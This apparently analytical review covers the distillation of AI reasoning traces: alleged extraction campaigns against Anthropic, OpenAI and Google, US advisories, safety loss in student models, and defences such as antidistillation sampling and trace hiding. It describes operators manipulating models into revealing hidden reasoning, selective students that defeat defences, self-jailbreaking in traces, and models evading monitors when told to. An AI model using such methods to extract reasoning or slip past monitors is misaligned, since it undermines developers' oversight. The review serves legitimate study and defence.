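No public experiment of either design seems to have tested biological weapons capabilities. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained a student on harmless biology answers but tested it only on chemistry. 日本時事新聞 reports OpenAI's warning that a model able to assist biological research could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but the article includes no biological test of distilled students.

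The chemistry result makes a similar effect plausible in biology, where much harmless knowledge is also close to harmful knowledge, but it doesn't show how large that effect would be. Even within chemistry, the gain fell by about two-thirds or more when the training questions came from a more distant branch.

No independent team appears to have repeated the chemistry experiment either. Other researchers could follow the general method with newer models, but Kaunismaa and colleagues withheld their exact tasks and rubrics because the details are sensitive. Researchers would need access to those materials, or would have to write new tasks whose scores might not be comparable. Repeating the experiment with newer teachers would be especially useful, since Claude 4 Opus is now several generations old and the effect grew with every release they tested.

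### From test scores to real harm

In the chemistry experiment, the experts judged written instructions, and nobody made anything from them. A person who wanted to follow the instructions would still need materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to avoid getting caught or injured. A student model's improvement at writing instructions could help such a person a lot or not at all.

The same gain in average quality matters much more for a strong student than for a weak one, but performance gap recovered doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Suppose a procedure has ten steps that must all be right, and mistakes in different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time gets the whole procedure right about 0.1% of the time. Improving to 60% per step raises this only to 0.6%, but improving from 90% to 95% raises it from 35% to 60%. Real users can notice and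 correct some errors, which would make an imperfect answer more useful than this calculation implies.

The gap between benchmark results and real harm is smaller for hacking, because a working exploit is already the tool an attacker needs, and copying it takes no effort. But ExploitBench uses known flaws, so an attacker still has to find a target that hasn't fixed the flaw and then get past its other defences. The difference between 26.2% and 36.0% also doesn't show which problems the better student solved, and a few exploits for widely used software would matter more than many for obscure programs.

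How much harm a distilled student adds also depends on what people could use instead. Kaunismaa and colleagues compare the student with its own starting model and with textbooks, but not with the best open model available at the time. That comparison matters more as open models such as Kimi K3 improve at hacking. An attacker who can already download Kimi K3 would gain little from a student that scores below it, but a student that scores above it would be a new danger, even if it had recovered only a small part of the gap to its teacher.

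## Records of trace collection from deployed models

The student models in the chemistry and hacking experiments learned from text that researchers had collected for the purpose. Developers can also take traces from public datasets or extract them from deployed models without permission. Anyone can inspect a public dataset, but almost everything known about unauthorised collection comes from the targeted companies and the US government.

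### Public trace datasets

DeepSeek released R1's weights but not the roughly 800,000 samples it used to train the smaller models, so other groups ran R1 and published their own samples. Two of the best-known early datasets, OpenThoughts-114k and OpenR1-Math-220k, have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The table compares them with three datasets from the experiments described earlier.

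| Dataset | Examples | Teacher | Main basis for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-114k | about 114,000 | R1 | Correct answers |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | about 220,000 problems | R1 | At least one correct trace per problem |
| s1.1 training data | about 1,000 | R1 | Difficulty, quality and variety |
| SafeChain | 40,000 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Safe responses |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | R1, given a safety policy | Safety, correct use of the rules, sound reasoning |

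Only the two datasets made for safety training were selected for safety. The other three consist mostly of maths, science and code, so a filter for harmful text would remove little from them. Yong and Bach's results with s1.1 suggest that removing harmful text wouldn't protect the student even so.

Publishing traces at least lets researchers look for the cause of a problem, as Yong and Bach did when they searched s1.1's training data for excuses. Nobody outside a company can do that with traces it keeps private.

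### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It alleges that the companies got access through resellers, which spread requests over many accounts and mixed them with other customers' traffic.

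| Company | Exchanges | What the requests were for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

Only part of this activity concerned reasoning traces. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step, which produces a plausible trace but not the one Claude used. Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's own traces in a later phase of its campaign, but Anthropic doesn't say how many Moonshot obtained. MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, and Anthropic doesn't list traces among MiniMax's targets.

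The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of their effect on a student model. The model s1.1 learned to reason from about 1,000 traces, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges may have had a substantial effect even though MiniMax had 13 million.

DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, the student would learn a tendency its developer chose, rather than one the teacher showed in normal use. A student's training therefore depends on the collector's requests as well as on the teacher.

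Anthropic bases its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases on what other companies saw on their own platforms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic describes its evidence in some detail, but outsiders can't check it without the underlying records. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from SCSP, an American think tank that studies technological competition with China, describes the figures as the provider's allegations, not independently verified counts.

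This kind of evidence is also better at showing who sent the requests than what happened to the responses. The MiniMax case comes closest to linking the requests to training. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

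### Larger figures later in 2026

In a letter to two US senators, Anthropic next accused Alibaba of illicitly distilling its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. SCSP reports that the campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

Anthropic published a much longer document in September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which also covers hacking, fraud and surveillance. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, and gives figures for five. The periods differ a lot, so the last column shows the approximate daily average.

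| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total for those two weeks is about 80 times the figure Anthropic reported for it in February. Some of the increase may be due to better detection. Alibaba's two figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

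Moonshot's 23 million exchanges may also include some that nobody used for training. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026), Anthropic claims that Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. It allegedly kept only a subset of these exchanges to train a reasoning model. If the 23 million include these relayed requests, the number of training examples could be far smaller.

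It is hard to tell from these totals how many reasoning traces the companies obtained. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), an aggregator's summary of another news story, says Alibaba's campaign targeted the chain of thought of two Claude Opus models. Anthropic's October update is better evidence that some extraction succeeded. EconoTimes reports that the number of reasoning tokens extracted through Anthropic's platform fell by a factor of 10 to 100 after Anthropic introduced new defences. Distillers must therefore have extracted some reasoning tokens before then, but the ratio doesn't show how many.

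Other American companies have made similar complaints. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* mentions a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against Google's Gemini, and a memo to Congress in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models.

### OpenAI's account of the July campaign

Most of the campaigns above sought several kinds of output. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes one aimed specifically at hidden reasoning. OpenAI says the operators manipulated its models into reproducing the protected reasoning in a form that users could read, without breaking its encryption or getting into stored conversations.

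The activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests that matched the extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI fully disrupted the operation.

The Hacker News describes the 16,000 as attempts, and neither news report gives the number that succeeded, which could be close to zero. If every attempt had returned a complete trace, those two days would have yielded 16 times as many traces as s1.1 was trained on, but only 2% as many samples as DeepSeek used for its student models.

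OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI. It published no technical evidence and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. The attribution doesn't cover all 15,000 users, since OpenAI isn't sure that all the activity was related. It is also weaker than Anthropic's attributions in February, which came with a description of the evidence.

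In August, researchers from MATS Research and other organisations had described a similar weakness in Claude, Gemini and GPT models. According to The Hacker News, they found that hidden reasoning can contain hazardous information even when the model refuses the request in its visible answer. A student trained on such a trace could learn what the teacher's refusal was meant to withhold. R1's lower HarmBench score when the grader read its traces suggests the problem isn't rare. But a collector who asks mostly about maths and code would seldom get such traces, and OpenAI doesn't describe the contents of any traces the operators obtained.

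### The US agencies' advisory

By this time the US government had made its own accusations. A White House memo from April 2026, which ASIS International quotes, described coordinated Chinese campaigns that used jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

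The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They also allege that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies list the extraction of reasoning traces among the more advanced tactics, and allege that MiniMax used chain-of-thought reasoning from Claude and Gemini models to improve its M2 model. For comparison, the dataset DeepSeek used to train the R1-distilled models had about 4.3 billion tokens.

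The dates in the DeepSeek entry are inconsistent. According to the agencies, DeepSeek took data from a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. The updated R1-0528 came out in late May 2025, so DeepSeek could have used some of the listed models to train it, but not all of them.

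| Teacher in the advisory | Released | Before R1? | Before R1-0528? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | By less than a week |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The agencies may have meant "V3" to include later versions such as V3.1, which DeepSeek released in August 2025. Even then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls well outside the period they give. They may have combined several campaigns into one list, or got the period wrong.

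This matters for R1 because many later students learned from its traces. The two listed teachers that were clearly available in time, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, don't produce a separate reasoning trace before answering. OpenAI's o1 does, and it was available in late 2024, but the agencies don't list it as a teacher for DeepSeek. They therefore name no plausible source of reasoning traces for the original R1, although DeepSeek could have trained it on GPT-4o's ordinary answers. That is compatible with DeepSeek's account of how R1-Zero learned to reason.

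Moonshot's entry includes GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download under the Apache 2.0 licence. Distilling it is therefore authorised under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, so it doesn't belong on a list of maliciously distilled models.

These mistakes don't refute the broader accusation. Before October, Anthropic had already described campaigns by five of the six companies in some detail. Its September report also mentions one distillation case involving its more advanced Fable or Mythos models, which fits the agencies' claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. But the agencies don't explain how they established which data went into which model. If they relied on records from the American companies, the advisory doesn't independently confirm those companies' claims.

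### The Chinese response and the Reuters review

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. EconoTimes quotes a spokesperson calling the accusations "groundless and legally unsound". According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry also argued that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique.

Chinese officials had made a similar argument in private talks in Chengdu in July 2026, where US Commerce Department officials raised the matter and warned that some collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard method and was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. The American companies distil their own models and accept the technique as legitimate, so defending it doesn't address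 their complaint, which is about fraudulent accounts and breaches of their terms.

A different kind of evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which appeared in November as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Here the developers themselves describe what they did:

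- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
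- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate AI agents.

These papers leave little doubt that Chinese developers train on American models' output, and the review found that the practice has spread from academic experiments into industry. Government documents encourage distillation in general but don't instruct companies to distil American models. The published examples are far smaller than the alleged campaigns and involve answers and plans that any user could see, so they aren't evidence that anyone obtained hidden traces.

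### How much distillation explains

In the Reuters article, a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The security agencies agree with Washington that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. They argue that the campaigns are too large and sophisticated to be a mere supplement. But while the size of a collection shows how much the company wanted the data, it doesn't show how much the data improved the resulting model.

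The timing doesn't settle the matter either. SCSP uses an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. By its approximate figures, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023, only 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and about 9 by November 2025. Later, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before the campaigns that Anthropic has counted, and the gap widened during 2025, when the agencies say several companies were collecting data. Earlier, undetected distillation could have contributed to the narrowing, and Chinese models might have fallen further behind without distillation. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering.

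DeepSeek's experiments with smaller models give some support to both sides. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did far better after imitating R1 than after reinforcement learning alone, so a good teacher can make a large difference. But R1 learned much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning, and a developer who relies on imitation still needs a strong starting model and plenty of computing power to reach the frontier. To measure how much distillation contributed to a model like Kimi K3, Moonshot would have to train a second copy without the American data. That would be very expensive, and Moonshot has no reason to do it.

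### American companies using the models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record covered it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs found that both startups and large companies are adopting the models because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

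A safety fault in one student can spread to many products. A company that downloads the weights also gets the model's refusals and dispositions, and may change them again by fine-tuning the model on its own data. However, the number of companies that use a model isn't evidence that it is unsafe, or that distillation made it so.

### From collected traces to an unsafe student

American developers regularly link trace collection to weaker safeguards. In February, Anthropic argued that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) stated that companies had in fact released such models without proportionally robust safeguards. OpenAI warns that extracted reasoning could be used to train another model that lacks the protections on OpenAI's products. None of these records measures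 how unsafe a student model became because of the traces.

Showing that trace collection made a released model less safe would require evidence of four things: the collector's requests succeeded, the traces went into a training set, a released model learned from that set, and that model is less safe than an otherwise identical one trained without the traces. OpenAI's figures cover only attempts at the first. Anthropic's evidence on MiniMax offers some support for the second and third, and the security agencies assert the third for several models. Researchers have made the comparison needed for the fourth only in controlled experiments.

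Z.ai is the closest case. Anthropic gives the company, under its older name Zhipu, as an example of a developer that distilled the hacking abilities of American models. In CAISI's tests, its GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but no exploit-writing tasks without malicious framing. This result would be expected if the students of American models gained hacking ability without the accompanying safeguards, but also if the developer trained its model to refuse obvious crimes and wanted it to be useful for security work. The timing is another difficulty, because GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and part of the collection that Anthropic counted took place in July.

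The agencies allege that Kimi K3 learned from Claude Fable 5, and government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. If the allegation is true, harmless-looking traces may have weakened its refusals, as they did in s1.1. Moonshot may equally have put little effort into safety training, or removed refusals that annoyed its users. Only Moonshot has the training data and earlier versions of the model that could show which happened.

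## Withholding or altering traces, and what it costs

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to these campaigns mainly by making their models' reasoning harder to collect. Every developer of a reasoning model has four broad options for how much of the trace to show.

| What users see | Who does this now | What a distiller can collect |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | DeepSeek's API, and anyone who runs an open-weight model | Everything the model writes |
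| A summary | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, if the user asks for it | Summaries and answers |
| No reasoning | Anthropic's newer models, by default | Answers |
| An altered trace | Mostly researchers, in experiments | Text that is readable but teaches less |

Closed developers have moved towards showing less of their models' reasoning, as Anthropic did after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Open-weight developers can't do this, because anyone who runs the model can read whatever it writes.

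In theory, a provider could alter the text so that customers can still follow the trace, but a distiller who pays to collect it wastes the money.

### Antidistillation sampling

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed the best-known way of altering traces to hinder distillation. The teacher model still samples from plausible next tokens, but with a bias towards those that would make a student model trained on them perform worse.

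The developer doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in. It also needs a loss $\ell$ that measures how badly the proxy does at the ability the developer wants to protect, such as maths.

Suppose the proxy, with weights $\theta_P$, took one small training step on a candidate token $v$ after the text $x$. Its loss on the protected task would change in proportion to

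$$\Delta(v)=\nabla\ell(\theta_P)\cdot\nabla\log p(v\mid x;\theta_P)$$

If $\Delta(v)$ is positive, learning from this token makes the proxy worse at the task. Computing a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, so Savani and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Before the teacher writes anything, the developer computes $g=\nabla\ell(\theta_P)$, the direction in which the proxy gets worse fastest. It saves a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved slightly in that direction.
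2. At each position in the trace, both copies give a probability for every possible next token. A token scores highly if the damaged copy finds it more likely than the original does:

$$\hat\Delta(v)=\frac{\log p(v\mid x;\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\log p(v\mid x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

3. The teacher, with weights $\theta_T$, adds this score to its own preference and samples the next token from

$$p_{\text{new}}(v)\propto\exp\left(\frac{\log p(v\mid x;\theta_T)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\hat\Delta(v)\right)$$

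Here $\epsilon$ is a small number, the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the teacher's choices are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores are −1 and +1. With $\tau=1$ and $\lambda=0.3$, the new probabilities are about 0.45 and 0.55, so the token that teaches less is now more likely.

Savani and colleagues tested this with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the student. They used school maths word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. For comparison, they also degraded the traces by raising the temperature. On GSM8K, high-temperature traces left the student worse off than no distillation only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect while the teacher still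 got 70% right. It also worked better than high temperatures on MATH, and it worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families.

But a drop to 70% is large for a teacher that normally gets 87% of these problems right. Its answers get worse because it writes them after the altered trace. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports roughly a 40% loss of accuracy for the student and a 20% loss for the teacher. Few customers would accept so many more errors so that someone else's model learns less.

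### Making the changes harder to notice

The altered traces also look strange. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found one containing "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber", and others that fell into loops of repeated tokens. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows a trace that switches language partway through an English problem, and offers a method that produces cleaner text. The sampling formula may explain these errors, because a nonsense token that the teacher would almost never choose can still be sampled if its score is high enough. In a trace of several hundred tokens, there are several hundred chances for this to happen.

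Visible flaws annoy customers and help the distiller, who can filter out the bad traces or use a small model to flag them. Hartman and colleagues therefore let the teacher write its trace normally and then delete a few sentences. They look for sentences with an unusually large influence on the rest of the trace, which interpretability researchers call thought anchors. To find them, they identify the parts of the network that keep attending to a handful of earlier sentences and record those sentences. They delete plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks first, because the calculation still makes sense without them. The final answer stays the same, and the method needs no proxy.

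Students learned less from the edited traces across several teachers, students and tests. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. Hartman and colleagues argue that a student inherits its teacher's anchors, and they compared how the two models ranked the sentences of 128 maths traces. The rankings' correlation was 0.78 after distillation but already 0.70 before it, so most of the agreement didn't come from the training.

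The deletions also make traces less useful to people who read them to check on a model, because these readers are often looking for a plan or a moment of doubt. The edited trace would look fluent and complete, so they would have no sign that anything was missing.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the traces instead. Students still learned poorly from the altered traces after DIPPER, a 2023 program that rewords and reorders whole paragraphs, had rewritten them to try to remove the changes. But a well-funded distiller would have much better rewriting tools.

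### Students that choose what to learn from

Most tests of these defences assume that the distiller trains on every trace equally. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, dropped that assumption. Their student estimates how much each trace $y$ for a problem $x$ would help it, then gives the trace a weight of

$$w(x,y)\propto e^{\eta\,v(x,y)},\qquad v(x,y)=-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\cdot\nabla\log p(y\mid x;\theta)$$

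where $\mathcal{L}$ is the student's loss on a separate set of problems with known solutions, and $\eta$ sets how selective it is. If two traces have values of 1 and −1 and $\eta=1$, the better one gets 88% of the weight.

The value $v$ is almost the same quantity that antidistillation sampling uses, but with the sign reversed, because $v$ is used to select the traces that harm a student model least, while antidistillation sampling favours tokens that would harm it.

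Allouah and colleagues used the same teacher, proxy and student models as Savani's team. They also tested a cheaper defence of their own, Product-of-Experts, which blends the two models' probabilities:

$$p_{\text{new}}(v)\propto p_{\text{teacher}}(v)^{1-\gamma}\,p_{\text{proxy}}(v)^{\gamma}$$

The blend suppresses tokens that the teacher gives a much higher probability than the proxy does, since those tokens probably reflect something the student hasn't yet learned.

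| Test | Defence | Teacher, % correct | Ordinary student, % | Selective student, % | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

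Antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's score on GSM8K by 5 points and an ordinary student's by 23. The selective student recovers about three-quarters of that loss, so it and the teacher end up losing about as much as each other. The defence also nearly triples the time the teacher takes to generate a trace.

A real distiller could do more than this student did, such as sending new requests or rewriting the traces, so the true leakage may be higher. But the student needs solved problems in the area it is meant to learn, which are plentiful in school maths but would be harder to find for long research or engineering tasks.

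Product-of-Experts also produced more readable traces than antidistillation sampling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated whether a reader could identify and check each step, and it gave high scores more often to the Product-of-Experts traces. A person who rated 30 of the traces without knowing their origin mostly agreed with Claude's ratings.

Reinforcement learning can also get a student round the defence. Javaheri and colleagues trained a very small Qwen student on traces altered at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. At first, the altered traces made the student perform worse. But after reinforcement learning, students trained at the two milder settings did almost as well as one that had learned from normal traces, and better than one that had only reinforcement learning. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but it also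 made the teacher nearly useless to customers. Javaheri and colleagues think even the 10% loss would be too much for a commercial product.

All of these experiments tested students on maths problems or exam questions, with no reported results on harmful requests. A trace that teaches a student less maths could still make it less likely to refuse such requests.

### Keeping hidden reasoning hidden

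Closed developers have relied on hiding their models' reasoning traces, and since the summer of 2026 they have also worked to prevent people from extracting them. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning, such as those in the campaign that began in July. It also runs classifiers on the input and the output. The output classifier includes what the model sends to external tools in its checks, because reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer.

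OpenAI measured the result with six AI attackers, which adapted their tactics and had only the information an outside user would have. The table shows their average success rate.

| Reasoning they tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original defences, % | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences, % |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| From the current question | 22.9 | 0.9 |

Both the model and the defences changed between the two columns, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also ran the test itself, against attackers it had chosen.

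Even so, the change would greatly increase the number of attacks needed to collect traces. If every success produced one complete trace, a distiller would once have needed about 1,850 attacks on earlier questions to collect 1,000 traces, the number used to train s1.1 to reason. At a success rate of 0.2%, it would need 500,000. It would do better to switch to the current question, where about 110,000 attacks would be enough. That is still feasible for an operation as large as the one Anthropic alleges against Alibaba, which involved 151 million exchanges, but only if its accounts stayed open. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

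In October 2026, Anthropic estimated, from real traffic rather than a test, that its new methods had cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. The range is wide, and Anthropic calls the evidence early. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the estimate would overstate the reduction if its classifiers missed a technique.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic's changes to prevent distillation. On its newest models, customers with recently created API accounts can't edit the earlier part of a conversation, and older Claude models can't read a newer model's reasoning. A two-stage classifier blocks extraction attempts, and accounts that keep trying face tighter limits. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after an attack began.

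These measures cost Anthropic money, because distillers are paying customers. It reports turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and giving up meaningful revenue. It also warns that one company's defences achieve little if distillers can move to a rival with weaker ones. This is a fair point, but Anthropic also benefits if its rivals bear the same costs.

### What summaries and answers still teach

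Even if these defences worked perfectly, distillers would still have the answers, and usually the summaries. Anthropic has measured how much losing the full traces matters in programming. According to 许, a model distilled from the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, while a model distilled from summaries scored 71.8%.

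The 8.6-point gap is close to the gaps in OpenAI's hacking experiment, and it is hard to interpret for the same reason, which is that the report gives no score for the starting model. If that model scored 70%, training on the summaries improved it very little, but if it scored 40%, the summaries produced nearly four-fifths of the improvement from full traces.

Independent researchers are more sceptical of summaries as a defence. Allouah and colleagues trained students on summaries from commercial models and found that even the ordinary, unselective students gained some ability. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained students on traces reconstructed from the summaries and answers that GPT-5.4 mini shows any user. A Llama student with 8 billion parameters scored 52.4% on MATH-500 after this training, while a copy trained directly on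 the summaries and answers scored 16.4%.

That comparison probably makes the reconstructed traces look better than they are. Meta reported a score of about 52% on the full MATH test when it released this Llama model, so the reconstructed traces may only have avoided the damage the summaries caused. The researchers saw similar damage in their Qwen student, whose score fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after training on answers alone.

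The result on JEEBench, a harder set of science and maths problems, is more convincing. There the Qwen student scored 31.6% with reconstructed traces and 19.7% with traces that a weak open model had written by itself, so the student seems to have gained some of GPT-5.4 mini's ability. The study used only small students and one small closed model. Nobody has shown publicly that reconstructed traces would help a large model as much, or help as much on tasks with hundreds of steps.

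A developer could release still less, but Javaheri and colleagues point out that this soon harms ordinary users. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs all the steps, just as a distiller does.

### What outsiders can no longer check

Hiding traces also hurts honest users. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them when a model works on its own. An agent's trace is often the first sign that it has stopped following instructions. For example, a user who sees a plan to delete a folder in the trace can stop the agent before it acts, but may otherwise find out only after the folder is gone.

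OpenAI relies on the same signal. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks traces can provide a richer signal for monitoring than actions and final outputs alone, and that it calls keeping them useful for monitoring a core goal of its research. Hiding the traces doesn't stop this monitoring, because OpenAI can still read them. But customers and outside researchers have to trust OpenAI to monitor the traces and tell them what it finds.

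Research on distillation shows how much outsiders can learn from full traces. Yong and Bach discovered self-jailbreaking by reading open models' traces, and Yamaguchi and colleagues needed them to find where a model decides to refuse. Outside researchers could not do either of these things with a closed model.

This loss is smaller if traces are a poor guide to what a model is doing. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its monitors when researchers instructed them to. But it found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in overall evaluations. O'Shei accepts that traces aren't always reliable. An imperfect warning can still be useful, especially to a customer who has no other way to see the model's plans.

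Safety is also a reason to hide traces. A trace can contain dangerous details that the model leaves out of its answer. A developer that publishes traces also has a motive to train the model to produce respectable-looking ones, which could teach it to keep its worst reasoning out of them. The traces would then be less useful for the developer's own monitoring too.

### Summaries and vetted access

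A summary keeps part of the benefit, since a user can see roughly how the model approached a problem and may notice an obvious misunderstanding. But Hartman and colleagues note that summaries can introduce false statements and leave out important steps. In Zhang and colleagues' data, GPT-5.4 mini's summaries were about a quarter as long as its traces. An excuse for answering a harmful request may be a single sentence, and a summary that omits it would make the reasoning look better than it was.

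Developers could also give full traces to vetted researchers and large customers, and summaries to everyone else. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggested similar vetting for access to advanced chemistry. This would preserve most of the scientific value, because far fewer people need to see the traces for a safety study than use a commercial product. But the developer would decide who qualifies and could turn away its critics. Other researchers might also be unable to repeat the work, as is already the case with OpenAI's comparison of full traces and summaries.

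Neither arrangement helps a small company that wants to know what its agent is about to do. A developer could run its own monitor over the hidden trace and warn the customer when something looks wrong, but the customer would have no way to check how often the monitor misses a problem.

### Slower and more expensive applications

The new protections also affect programs that have no use for the traces. Many applications edit a conversation while it is in progress. A coding agent might replace old messages with a short summary, or shorten a long error log, so that there is less text to pay for at the next step.

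With GPT-6.2, OpenAI ties each piece of hidden reasoning to the conversation that came before it. If a program changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed. According to 日本時事新聞, the model then has to think again, which uses more tokens and takes longer, and the answers are sometimes worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the end of a conversation without changing earlier messages, and it provides its own tool for shortening conversations that keeps the later reasoning intact. Developers can probably adapt well-maintained applications quickly, but old software may become slower and more expensive.

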